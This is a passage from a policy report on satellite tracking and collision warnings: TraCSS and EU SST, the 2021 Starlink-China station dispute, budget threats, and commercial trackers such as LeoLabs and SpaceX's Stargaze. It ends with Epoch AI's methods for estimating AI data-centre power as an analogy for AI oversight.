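*Advancing Concepts for Global Coordination on SSA* (Borowitz, Pérez Hernández and colleagues, 2025) examines why warnings from TraCSS and EU SST differ. Staff from both sides went through each service and drew up 34 questions that one tracking system should be able to answer for another. They found that the two systems search zones of different sizes around each satellite, at different intervals. The systems also use different estimates of the objects' size, different space weather data and different methods of calculating orbits and risk. Explaining these choices to each other already helps,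 since each side can often trace a disagreement to its cause without changing its own system.

The two systems also use different thresholds for a dangerous conjunction. In low orbit, TraCSS declares an emergency when the chance of collision is above one in 10,000, the expected miss is under a kilometre and the pass is less than three days away. EU SST's standard threshold for a "high interest event" is a chance of five in 10,000 within three days, though in some cases it also considers the geometry of the encounter. If two satellites were expected to pass 500 metres apart in two days, with a one-in-3,000 chance of collision, TraCSS would class the pass as an emergency, but it would fall below the European threshold. If the expected miss were 1.2 kilometres and the chance one in 1,000, only EU SST would flag the pass. EU SST also encourages operators to move in a high interest event, whereas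 TraCSS has not told them what it expects them to do in an emergency.

The study gives priority to passes that only one system considers dangerous, especially when both satellites can manoeuvre. If one satellite's operator uses only EU SST and the other's uses only TraCSS, they may receive contradictory advice without realising it.

Borowitz and colleagues then considered how much the two systems could share. Sharing everything would clash with security and commercial restrictions, even between close partners. The most limited option would cover only warnings about high-risk passes that involve users of both systems and at least one satellite that can move. They recommended a middle option, in which the systems exchange warnings and predicted paths whenever either flags a high-risk pass involving a registered satellite. Much of this would be easy for the American side, because TraCSS already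 publishes its emergency notices. Many operators have also allowed Space-Track.org to pass their American warnings to EU SST, which had no equivalent arrangement for sending its own warnings back.

This compromise is realistic, but it leaves out the raw measurements, which Hejduk considered the key to making the predictions agree. It also depends on at least one system detecting the danger, and probability dilution could cause both to miss it.

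The 2025 study left the detailed procedures for later work. In 2026, the two services published another joint study, on exchanging information during operations. The Commerce Department has also explored stationing TraCSS staff at EU SST temporarily, so that people with access to both systems could assess a dangerous pass together. The AMOS Conference, an annual meeting on space tracking in Hawaii, includes this idea in its *2025 Key Findings International SSA STM Operator Exchange* (2026).

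### What any sharing agreement has to settle

These arrangements differ considerably, but their drafters all had to address the same six issues, as would anyone who wanted to share monitoring data in another field.

- Scope. The parties need to agree which data they will share, when, and for what purpose. TraCSS users may use full conjunction data messages only for flight safety, but may use products derived from them for anything.

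- Reciprocity. Some keepers ask for more in return than others. EU SST requires operators in low orbit to send their predicted paths at least once a day, while TraCSS only encourages this. China has supplied telescopes to countries including Peru, Pakistan and Iran through a regional organisation, and a Chinese observatory analyses the results, according to Pavesi. Partners with little equipment can thus contribute a good place to observe from.

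- Onward sharing. A strict ban may persuade the keeper to release more, but it can also stop a recipient from warning someone else. Read literally, § 2274 requires an operator to get approval before showing its warning to the owner of the other satellite. TraCSS allows users to publish products based on its warnings, provided that nobody can reconstruct the original from them.

- Liability. A keeper that nobody can sue has less reason to hold back an uncertain warning, but also less reason to be careful, and a recipient who suffers from a mistake has no remedy. Pavesi suggests a standard for the opposite case, in which a state keeps quiet and someone is harmed. It would depend on what the state knew and how likely the harm was.

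- Correction of errors. TraCSS users must make reasonable efforts to submit accurate data and keep them up to date. The office makes no similar promise to them. In orbit this matters less than it might, since new observations soon replace an old prediction. A false report that a company had lost control of an AI system would not expire in this way, so the sender would need a duty to withdraw it and to tell everyone who had received it.

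- Termination. The office can close a TraCSS account for any reason and without notice, but the user keeps a permanent licence to the data already received. This costs the office little, because most predictions of where a satellite will be are useless within weeks. If the data described a way around an AI model's safeguards, a departing partner could go on using them until the developer fixed the weakness.

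## Trust and dependence when one state keeps the catalogue

A satellite operator who relies on American collision warnings faces the risk that the warnings are wrong or incomplete, and the risk that they stop. Trust is the belief that the data are accurate and complete, and dependence is the lack of a replacement if the data stop. A university with one small satellite may trust the warnings fully and have no replacement for them. China trusts them much less, and it would lose less if they ended because it has its own radars and telescopes.

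Three tests help to tell how exposed a recipient is:

- Can it check the data? A recipient that can observe even a few of the listed objects for itself will notice if the keeper gets them badly wrong.
- Can it replace them? This takes a second supplier, or enough sensors to build a catalogue.
- Can the keeper cut it off? The keeper might do so on purpose, or simply run out of money.

Checking another state's catalogue costs much less than replacing it. One telescope can confirm a handful of entries on a clear night, while a full catalogue needs sensors around the world and people to match millions of observations to objects.

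### What the public catalogue leaves out

The United States does not publish the orbits of its secret military satellites. The public catalogue lists most of them with a number and a bland name, such as "USA" followed by three digits, but without orbital data. The military also withholds the orbits of some allies' satellites.

Hiding a satellite is still difficult. Before a launch, the authorities warn pilots and ships away from the areas where rocket stages will fall, and those warnings reveal the direction of the orbit. Amateurs then watch the right part of the sky around dusk or dawn, when the ground is dark but the satellite is still in sunlight, and time its passage against the stars. A few sightings are enough to find it again. In April 2010 the US Air Force launched the X-37B, a small uncrewed spaceplane, without publishing its orbit. Amateurs in several countries found it within about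 a month.

Allied governments have found secret satellites too. In 2007 SpaceNews reported that France's Graves military radar had detected 20 to 30 satellites in low orbit that were missing from the American public data. When the French raised this, their American counterparts replied that objects outside the published catalogue did not exist. A French official said that some of the objects had solar panels. The French hoped to use their list to persuade the United States to stop publishing the orbits of French military satellites.

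These omissions do less damage to trust than errors would. Everyone knows roughly what the Americans leave out and why, and leaving out a spy satellite does not make the entry for a spent rocket stage less accurate. The omissions do create a problem for an operator whose satellite passes close to a secret one. It cannot assess the danger from public data, so it has to rely on the US military to warn it or to move the secret satellite. A state that kept a catalogue of AI systems would presumably leave out its own secret projects as well, and outsiders could not spot those from the ground as they can satellites.

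The High Accuracy Catalog, which the military uses for its collision checks, is harder to verify because outsiders never see all of it. Many operators can check the part that covers their own satellites, which often measure their position to within a few metres. Every conjunction data message includes the military's estimate of where the operator's satellite will be, and if that is far from the satellite's own measurements, the operator has reason to doubt the warning. But a close match is little evidence that the military has an accurate position for the other object, which may be a dead rocket stage that the sensors rarely see.

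Some companies can now trade data for better access. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, reports that SpaceX receives data from the High Accuracy Catalog in return for observations from the cameras on its Starlink satellites. The Space Force says it has exchanges with several companies, and that the data are unclassified and part of what it already gives the Commerce Department for TraCSS. A Space Force official said SpaceX could use the data in its own operations but not for commercial benefit. Nobody has published the agreement, so other operators cannot tell how much better SpaceX's tracking data are than theirs. A country with no sensors has little to offer in exchange.

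### The Starlink dispute of 2021

China moved its space station twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites. It reported both cases to the UN Secretary-General in a *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China* (United Nations, 2021), citing Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts. The station was flying at about 390 kilometres. In May and June, Starlink-1095 descended from 555 kilometres to about 382, and the station moved to avoid it on 1 July. Starlink-2305 was still manoeuvring when it approached on 21 October. China said it did not know how the satellite would manoeuvre and had difficulty assessing the error in its predicted orbit, so it moved the station again.

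The United States replied in a *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* (United Nations, 2022). It said that Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision on either date, and had sent no emergency notice because neither pass met its emergency criteria. It added that it had been giving China warnings since 2014 and knew of no Chinese attempt to contact it about these passes.

An outsider could check part of this using public orbital data. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell did so and confirmed that both encounters had happened. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reproduces his analysis. In July the station moved about three and a half hours before a pass that would otherwise have come within roughly a kilometre, and the Starlink satellite seems to have made a small manoeuvre at about the same time. In October the station moved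 almost 19 hours before a predicted pass within one kilometre, and the Starlink satellite does not appear to have moved.

McDowell's analysis supports China's account of what happened, but it cannot show whether the astronauts were in danger. Public orbital data has large enough errors that a predicted miss of one kilometre could turn out to be a near miss or a comfortable pass. Either government or SpaceX could have helped outsiders judge the danger by releasing the expected miss distance, but none of them did.

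Both governments may have been right by their own standards. A rule like the one TraCSS now uses requires a high chance of collision as well as a short distance, so two objects can pass very close together without triggering an emergency notice. NASA is more cautious with the International Space Station, and closely examines anything predicted to enter a box around it that is four kilometres deep and 50 kilometres long and wide. A pass within one kilometre would have been well inside that box. Space Command told Breaking Defense that it had no separate criteria for crewed spacecraft because its existing screening had worked well for more than a decade.

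The two sides probably also had different information. Space Command receives planned paths from operators, so it may have had a good forecast for a Starlink satellite that looked unpredictable to China. Poor data can hide a danger, so an operator responsible for a crew might reasonably move its spacecraft even if it calculates a small chance of collision. Silverstein also suggests that the two countries' instruments or methods may have given different answers.

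China objected to the calculation, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, also said the United States was "in no position to unilaterally set a threshold of emergency collision criteria". Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, an American space sustainability organisation, agreed that no single operator could decide how close was too close. But Space Command has to use some threshold for sending emergency notices, and in practice its choice determines when other countries receive them.

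The episode also shows that the absence of a warning is much harder to check than a warning. A warning gives a time and two objects, so the recipient can check it with its own sensors. If no warning comes, the keeper may have judged the pass safe, missed it, or sent the message to an address no longer in use. To find out which, the recipient needs a catalogue of its own, or at least the keeper's criteria and calculations. A government that heard nothing from an AI warning service would be in the same position.

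The two countries also communicated poorly. Zhao said China had emailed the United States several times after the incidents and received no answer, while the State Department said it had no record of any such attempt. Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, had said that the company checked for close approaches to China's station and passed the information to the State Department, but that it did not know what happened to the information afterwards. According to Breaking Defense (2022), the UN office that received the complaint has no official role in mediating such disputes.

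On 12 February 2022 China began publishing the orbit of its space station daily, in the same two-line format as the American public catalogue. Other operators could then plan around the station without relying only on American data.

### A service that lives from budget to budget

The United States has never publicly threatened to cut an operator off from collision warnings for political reasons. The more immediate risk to TraCSS has come from the US budget. In 2024 the Office of Space Commerce had about $65 million, and TraCSS took most of it. Payload's *NOAA Proposes Terminating TraCSS Program* reported that the Trump administration proposed $10 million for fiscal 2026 and an end to the programme. The administration argued that the office had failed to finish TraCSS under President Biden and that companies and the Defense Department could do the job between them. The proposal reversed Trump's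 own first-term order for the service.

Richard DalBello, who had run the office under Biden, answered that the military had neither the focus nor the capacity to serve a fast-growing commercial sector, and that no single company offered a comprehensive, authoritative service. Industry groups representing more than 450 companies lobbied against the cut, according to The Space Review. Two groups warned that many American tracking companies would probably go out of business without TraCSS. The office buys data and services from such companies, so the cut threatened the groups' members' revenue as well as safety.

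Congress kept the programme going. ISS Tracker's *House bill restores funding for TraCSS* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $60 million and that the final spending law for 2026 gave the office $52.5 million. But the House committee urged the Commerce Department to avoid duplicating systems and to use technology that the military had already proved, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate*.

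The 2018 directive had promised basic safety data "free of direct user fees", but an executive order in December 2025 deleted those words. In March 2026, officials said they had not decided to charge anyone. Taylor Jordan, head of the Office of Space Commerce, told a conference that users might contribute data instead of money, according to ISS Tracker's *Office of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees*.

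A month later the department requested $11 million for fiscal 2027. SpaceNews' *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS* (2026) reports that the plan would cut 16 posts and keep the test version of TraCSS while the administration worked out a new structure, possibly with fees. Jordan later told a House subcommittee that the request did allow work on TraCSS to continue. According to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*, he said the government would still provide the data and was considering a government system, a contractor-owned system, or buying the data as a service. A House bill would again restore the money.

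In autumn 2026 TraCSS had more users than ever but was still officially a pilot. An industry source told FedScoop that it was operational in all but name. The administration had not yet announced who would own the finished service or whether users would pay for it.

Even modest fees could cause trouble. If the office had recovered its whole 2026 budget equally from the roughly 15,600 satellites in the pilot, operators would have paid about $3,400 per satellite for the year. That is little for a large communications satellite but might matter to a university. SpaceX, which has its own tracking service, would have paid about 70% of the total. If operators left to avoid the fee, they would stop sending their planned paths to TraCSS, and its warnings would become less reliable for everyone who stayed. Asking for data instead of money would avoid this problem for operators, but a government with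 no satellites or sensors would have nothing to contribute.

Cancelling TraCSS would not have ended American warnings at once, because Space-Track.org is still running. But the military plans to give up routine warnings, and foreign users have no say over what replaces them. Congress rescued TraCSS partly because American companies lobbied for it. Operators in countries such as Egypt and Brazil benefited but had no influence themselves. Foreign users of a shared AI catalogue would be just as exposed if it depended on annual funding from one country's legislature.

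### How other states hedge

The European Union's shared tracking programme, EU SST, is the most open alternative. Silverstein describes its purpose as including autonomy and security as well as safety. Its portal lets operators who receive a warning agree on what to do. But many of its sensors belong to national armed forces, as Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* notes, so the programme makes European operators less dependent on the American military and somewhat more dependent on several European ones.

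China tracks objects in space partly through the Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization, which it leads and whose first telescopes are in Peru, Pakistan and Iran. Since 2012 the organisation has added sites in Indonesia and Thailand. It chose telescopes because they are cheap to build and maintain. It has also approved a second network to track debris, with telescopes planned in every member state. The partners gain some tracking of their own satellites without relying on the United States, but they do not become independent, since China leads the project.

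Russia inherited the only Cold War tracking system comparable to the American one. Its missile-warning radars also follow satellites, and it has specialised sites such as Okno, a group of telescopes in the mountains of Tajikistan. Russia could probably do without American data for most purposes. But it offers foreign operators no public service on the scale of Space-Track.org, so most other countries cannot fall back on its system.

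Japan has its own radar and telescopes but has chosen to work closely with the United States. Tsyrulneva says the American sensor on a Japanese navigation satellite, launched in 2025, is meant to feed near-real-time data into the US network. This makes Japan more valuable to the Americans, which gives it some protection against being cut off, but if the two countries fell out, Japan would still have to replace much of what it now receives.

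India began a project called NETRA in 2019 to build up its own radars and telescopes, and its space agency has a control centre for the work in Bengaluru. The agency still receives tens of thousands of American collision alerts a year, and it recalculates the risk using its own, more precise data on where the Indian satellites are. It often still relies on the United States for the position of the other object.

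Companies offer another fallback. LeoLabs, an American radar company, says it tracks 99.3% of the objects in the US public catalogue. A foreign government that bought this data would be less exposed to cuts in the Commerce Department's budget, but it would still depend on a supplier subject to American law.

None of these arrangements passes all three tests as well as owning a worldwide network would. Most governments can realistically aim to check some of the American data and to have another source of basic warnings.

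### Whether duplicate catalogues are worth having

Defenders of the American service can fairly point out that it has been free, open to nearly everyone and useful for years despite its gaps. No two whole satellites are known to have collided since the 2009 accident. Luck is part of the explanation, but a rough calculation suggests that avoidance matters too. If every active satellite faced the same debris as the one in NASA's example at 700 kilometres, with a pass within 20 metres once in 160 years, the roughly 16,800 active satellites would have about 105 such passes a year. If a collision requires a pass within five metres, the combined radius of the two objects, the target area is sixteen times smaller, and about six or seven of those passes would be collisions each year.

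The real figure is probably lower, because most satellites fly at lower altitudes with less debris. Some operators also have their own data, so not every avoided collision is due to American warnings. Yet preventing even one collision every few years would justify a budget of $52.5 million, given the damage a single cloud of debris can do. A government that refused American warnings because the catalogue was incomplete would make its own satellites less safe.

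Building more catalogues also has drawbacks. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation warned in 2022 that as more countries built tracking networks, they would disagree more often about where objects were and where they were going. Silverstein adds that many organisations use private prediction software. An operator with two contradictory warnings often cannot find out why they differ, and may have only hours to decide what to do.

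With a single catalogue, operators would no longer see conflicting estimates, but the errors behind them would remain. In April 2021, analysts' estimates for the two dead objects differed tenfold, a sign of how uncertain both were. An operator who had seen only one estimate would have had no reason to question it.

A second catalogue provides this kind of check only if its keeper makes its own observations. Two services that start from the same American measurements may agree because they share the same mistake. Each side should therefore collect data independently before sharing it, as in the joint American and European study.

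## Commercial satellite trackers

Several companies now watch satellites with their own radars, telescopes and cameras, and sell or give away what they find. A government that doubts an American warning can therefore get a second opinion without building its own network. The value of that opinion depends on what the company can detect and who its customers are.

### The companies and their sensors

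LeoLabs, a Californian company, tracks objects in low orbit by radar. Payload counted six of its radar sites around the world, and SatNews (2025) reported that it was tracking nearly 25,000 objects. LeoLabs claims to cover 99.96% of the active satellites in the US military's public catalogue and 98.56% of the debris. If the catalogue holds about 25,000 objects in low orbit, the company misses roughly 170 pieces of debris and five working satellites. These figures measure how many of the catalogued objects LeoLabs can find, not how accurately it predicts their paths. They also don't cover secret satellites, because the public catalogue gives no orbits for those.

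Slingshot Aerospace and ExoAnalytic Solutions, also American, rely mainly on telescopes. According to Payload, Slingshot has 150 optical sensors. NorthStar, a Canadian company, puts its sensors on satellites, where clouds cannot block the view. Maxar, which sells satellite images of the Earth, has also photographed other spacecraft.

COMSPOC sells software that calculates orbits from other people's data. In a 2022 Commerce Department trial, its results for geostationary satellites were, by its own estimate, seven times more accurate than the existing standard. It attributed the improvement to the Space Data Association, a clearing house founded in 2009 through which operators voluntarily share information, including planned manoeuvres that military trackers may not know about.

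Governments usually publish where an object is but little about what it is doing, and companies have often disclosed more. In January 2022 ExoAnalytic reported that its telescopes had watched a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, tow a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of the geostationary belt. China had said only that Shijian-21 would test ways of reducing debris. When the communications satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in October 2024, the Space Force at first reported about 20 pieces, and ExoAnalytic was soon tracking 57.

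Companies sometimes detect events in orbit before the military does. Kratos' *Out of the Silos* quotes an American general, Douglass Schiess, as saying that a company gave the first sign of a satellite break-up. The military could then announce it within six to eight hours, instead of the usual 24 to 48. Kratos sells services to the military and has an interest in such stories, but his account fits ESA's finding that other networks identified most of the fragments from new break-ups in 2025.

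### How the US government became a customer

The Department of Defense long relied on its own sensors to track objects in space. In 2023, GAO's *Space Situational Awareness* recommended that the department regularly check what companies were offering and whether their data met its needs. Buying data can help fill gaps that GAO's *National Security Space* (2026) attributes to the uneven distribution of the government's ground sensors around the world. It also spares the military the cost of developing new sensors.

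The main military buyer is the Space Force's Joint Commercial Operations cell, in Colorado Springs. It works with unclassified data and buys through the contractor-run Global Data Marketplace. GAO found that the cell spent $76.8 million on commercial data between January 2023 and September 2025, or about $28 million a year. The Space Force as a whole spent nearly $124 million on commercial space data and services from 2023 to 2025 (Albon, 2026, *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data*).

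Some trackers also work with the US military on classified matters, through a separate body called the Commercial Integration Cell. Its members receive secret briefings on threats and have representatives on the floor of a military operations centre. To join, a company must already have a defence contract and staff with security clearances. SpaceX was an original member. LeoLabs joined later and ExoAnalytic was about to, as Erwin reported in *U.S. military increases reliance on commercial industry for space intelligence*. Other governments may reasonably wonder how freely these companies would contradict the US military.

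The same data can serve collision warnings and military intelligence. In September 2025 the Office of Space Commerce and the Joint Commercial Operations cell jointly bought a licence to the LeoLabs catalogue. LeoLabs (2025) described this as the first time several US agencies had worked together to use its data at scale. The contract lasted six months, according to ISS Tracker's *LeoLabs lands interagency contract to feed TraCSS and track adversarial spacecraft*. The military cell wanted the data for threat assessments, while the civil office was still working out how to use them in TraCSS. By March 2026 the Space Force was using more private data to judge whether foreign satellites threatened American ones, as Erwin (2026) reported in *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms*.

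A state that wanted to share purchased data with other governments would have to negotiate that right, and probably pay for it. The price of a company's data on the Global Data Marketplace varies with the rights the buyer obtains. GAO also reported concerns about licences and about whether the government could keep its access in the long run.

LeoLabs is also helping to modernise the military's sensors. In September 2026 it joined a team led by SciTec, another American company, which has a $93.7 million contract to upgrade ground-based radars, according to LeoLabs (2026). Government money helps LeoLabs stay in business as an alternative to the government's catalogue, but also makes it less independent.

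### Stargaze

In January 2026 SpaceX announced Stargaze, a tracking system that uses the star trackers already on its Starlink satellites. A star tracker is a small camera that photographs the stars and compares them with a stored map to work out which way the satellite is pointing. Other objects in orbit also appear in the photographs. SpaceX's *Stargaze* explains that software picks out these objects, combines the observations and calculates the objects' orbits.

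Each picture shows an object's direction but not its distance, so the software has to combine several sightings. The error in position is smaller when the camera is closer to the object. If a camera can measure direction to within ten arcseconds (a 360th of a degree), the sideways error for an object 50 kilometres away would be about 2.4 metres. For a ground telescope with the same precision, 1,000 kilometres from the object, it would be about 48 metres. The timing must be precise too, because an object passing at ten kilometres a second covers ten metres in a millisecond.

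SpaceX says its Stargaze system uses nearly 30,000 star trackers and records about 30 million transits a day, or roughly one per camera every minute and a half. If Stargaze saw 25,000 objects equally often, it would record each about 1,200 times a day, while conventional networks typically observe an object only a few times a day. But the sightings must be very uneven, and many are probably of other Starlink satellites, whose positions SpaceX already knows.

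Frequent observation is most useful when a satellite changes course without notice. SpaceX describes a case from late 2025 involving a Starlink satellite and a satellite whose operator was not sharing its planned path. Until five hours before their closest approach, the two were expected to pass about 9,000 metres apart. Then the other satellite manoeuvred, and the expected distance shrank to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change and sent out new warnings, and within an hour of the detection the Starlink satellite reacted.

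SpaceX says older methods would have been too slow, which is plausible. The 19th squadron screens satellites one to three times a day, so a manoeuvre five hours before a pass could easily fall between two checks. But SpaceX chose this example to promote its own system and has not named the other satellite. The case shows that others can sometimes detect a manoeuvre without the owner's help, although only after it has begun.

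SpaceX first tested its Stargaze warning platform with a little over a dozen operators. The platform opened to outside operators in August, according to SmallSat News (2026). An operator submits its satellites' predicted paths, including precise GPS positions and planned manoeuvres. SpaceX checks them against its own catalogue and the paths of its Starlink satellites, then sends free conjunction data messages. SpaceX aims to deliver results within minutes and says the industry standard is several hours. This is a good offer for a university or small company that cannot afford to buy tracking data.

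Stargaze still has large gaps. Starlink's *Stargaze* acknowledges that the system does not track every object in the public radar catalogues. The cameras fly only where Starlink satellites do, and a government expert told Breaking Defense that the system could not monitor orbits above the lower part of low orbit. "Their star trackers aren't telescopes," the expert said. Small or dark debris is harder for such cameras to detect, and they cannot see an object by reflected sunlight while it is in the Earth's shadow. An operator who receives no warning from Stargaze therefore cannot assume that the way is clear.

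### The exchange with the High Accuracy Catalog

On 23 September 2026, Breaking Defense revealed that SpaceX exchanges Stargaze observations for data from the High Accuracy Catalog. According to EconoTimes, government and industry sources described the arrangement, and a Space Force official confirmed that both sides had signed it. The Joint Commercial Operations cell handles the exchange. Initial accounts suggested a more unusual arrangement, with *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relaying that SpaceX had "unique access" to classified data.

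The Space Force disputed part of this a week later. A spokesperson said it had exchanges with several companies and that the data were controlled but unclassified, meaning the government restricts them without treating them as secret.

The Space Force did not say which data SpaceX receives or whether other companies get the same data. It is also unclear when the exchange began. SpaceX may use the data in its own operations but not for commercial benefit. The agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how it is supposed to keep the data out of the service SpaceX offers to others. Internal and commercial use may be hard to separate, because SpaceX uses the same system, Stargaze, to protect its own satellites and to warn outside operators. Those operators pay nothing, but better warnings could still benefit SpaceX commercially by attracting them to its platform.

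The government benefits from the exchange because it gets frequent observations of low orbit without building sensors, and because better data for SpaceX reduce the risk that a Starlink satellite will hit something. Competitors worry that the catalogue could improve Stargaze and put them at a disadvantage, though their sources had no evidence that it had changed any Stargaze product so far. The Space Force may also buy fewer observations from companies that rely partly on those sales, now that SpaceX supplies observations in exchange for data.

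### More checks, or a new dependence

Independent trackers make a government's catalogue easier to check. When China complained about Starlink satellites in 2021, McDowell had to use public orbital data, which were too imprecise to show how dangerous the encounters had been. A company with good tracking of both spacecraft could have published its own estimate of the danger. Moriba Jah, a space-tracking researcher, made the general case in SpaceNews' *Stargazing into the future of SSA* (2026). He asks his students how anyone could tell that a particular clock was the best in the world, and answers that they would need hundreds of clocks to compare.

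By this argument, it is better to have many trackers, but Stargaze might reduce their number. It costs SpaceX relatively little to run because it uses star trackers that the company's satellites need anyway, while LeoLabs has to recover the cost of its radars from customers. Patton (2026), in *Space-Traffic Management and SSA Policy*, warns that Stargaze could become the main source of tracking data for low orbit and concentrate essential safety services in one company.

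Stargaze poses a limited threat to commercial trackers. They have always competed with free warnings from the US military, and have survived by selling more frequent observations, better analysis and information about foreign satellites. Stargaze does not replace any of these services above low orbit. But it competes with the trackers on the frequency of observations, and could leave them more dependent on military customers, who are less likely to let them publish their findings.

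SpaceX has a strong incentive to make Stargaze accurate because it relies on the system itself. But by Look Up's count, SpaceX also operates about two-thirds of all active satellites, so it will often be a party to the close approaches that Stargaze reports. If another operator disputed a near miss with a Starlink satellite, SpaceX would be supplying evidence about its own conduct. Richard DalBello, the former head of the Office of Space Commerce, welcomed Stargaze but argued that civil space traffic still needs a neutral service "that isn't tied to any single operator's platform, incentives, or service terms".

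The Trump administration's argument that companies could replace TraCSS therefore depends on which companies remain. Several competing suppliers could replace some of what the office does. If free warnings drove most of them out of the market, the government would hand the job to the largest satellite operator.

### Four questions for a private tracker

Some private organisations already do comparable work on AI. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing capacity, and METR and Artificial Analysis test models. Anyone relying on a private tracker, whether of satellites or AI, should ask four questions.

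A company that earns most of its money from one government has a reason not to embarrass that government. LeoLabs also has commercial customers, but its Space Force contracts are important to it. SpaceX funds Stargaze itself, but it has an interest in protecting its own satellite fleet, and the Space Force is a major customer for its other services. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX two contracts together worth more than $6 billion, according to EconoTimes.

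The satellite in ExoAnalytic's 2022 disclosure was Chinese. An American company whose staff hold security clearances is much less likely to publish the movements of an American spy satellite. A foreign government that wants to check on the United States would do better with a tracker based elsewhere, such as Look Up in France, though that company would probably be similarly discreet about French satellites. Objects can also be missing from a tracker's data for technical reasons, as those in higher orbits are from Stargaze's.

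**Who can audit the predictions?** As with the military's catalogue, satellite operators can check a company's predictions for their own satellites but not for debris, so a useful audit needs another tracker's observations or access to the company's raw data. SpaceNews reported in March 2026 that SpaceX's Stargaze had not had an independent assessment. The Office of Space Commerce announced in *NOAA, SpaceX Enter Cooperative Agreement for Automated Collision Avoidance R&D* that it would evaluate SpaceX's collision-avoidance software, but that agreement, which involves no payment, does not cover Stargaze. Stewart Bain, the head of NorthStar, told SpaceNews that government would always have a role in validating tracking data.

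A commercial tracker may go bankrupt, change its terms or find a more profitable use for its sensors. SpaceX could end its free service, and a six-month contract like the one with LeoLabs guarantees little after it ends. A customer can negotiate notice of closure and the right to keep old data, but it needs another supplier with working sensors to keep receiving warnings.

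## Tracking the computing power used for AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains the nearest thing AI has to a public satellite catalogue. It lists 99 data centres, most of them in the United States, and estimates each one's power supply, computing capacity and cost. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Its computing equipment has an estimated 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power available. The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 MW in August 2026. By early November a 1,037 MW site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

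Owners of the largest AI data centers cannot easily hide them. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs more land than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment has to shed about a gigawatt of heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* identifies the huge chillers that remove this heat as the main reason outsiders can find such sites.

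Because few firms design AI chips, observers can also estimate computing power from chip sales. Epoch AI uses the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei to estimate the world's stock of AI computing power. In January 2026 the total was above 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One H100e is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Observers can use the world total to estimate how much the catalogue is missing.

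A data centre also stays in one place, so an analyst who has located it only needs to check back to see what has changed. Trackers, by contrast, have to keep observing a satellite or they lose it.

### From an image to an estimate

The search usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched satellite images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

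From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, so analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

The cooling equipment then gives an estimate of size. Analysts count the units and fans and measure the fans' diameter. They compare these with the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products to work out how much heat each unit can remove. Then

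IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

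Permits can help in estimating a data centre's power capacity. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists how many generators it may have and how powerful they are. Operators often install enough backup power to cover the whole site, though the largest AI sites increasingly have less. The permit application may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

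To estimate computing capacity, the analysts divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network. If they don't know which chips are inside, they assume the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier. For example, they would assume that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

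The analysts compare several methods where they can. For the Abilene site, they had six sources, including the substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and direct reports of its power capacity. The resulting estimates of each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 500 MW would therefore probably have between 360 and 700 MW of IT power. The cooling model could in theory be off by a factor of two, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

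Larger mistakes happen when someone misreads the image. The analysts once took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

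The catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller sites, which are harder to find, and in data centres that opened before 2024, which the catalogue mostly leaves out. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based on financial reports and analysts' figures.

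An observer can also know a site's power supply and still be badly wrong about its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision on 6 November 2026 to the estimates for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The estimated power changed only from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 H100e to 53,000. The analysts now believed the site held a mixture that included older Huawei chips and an Nvidia model, rather than about 100,000 chips of one Huawei model.

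### A training run in numbers

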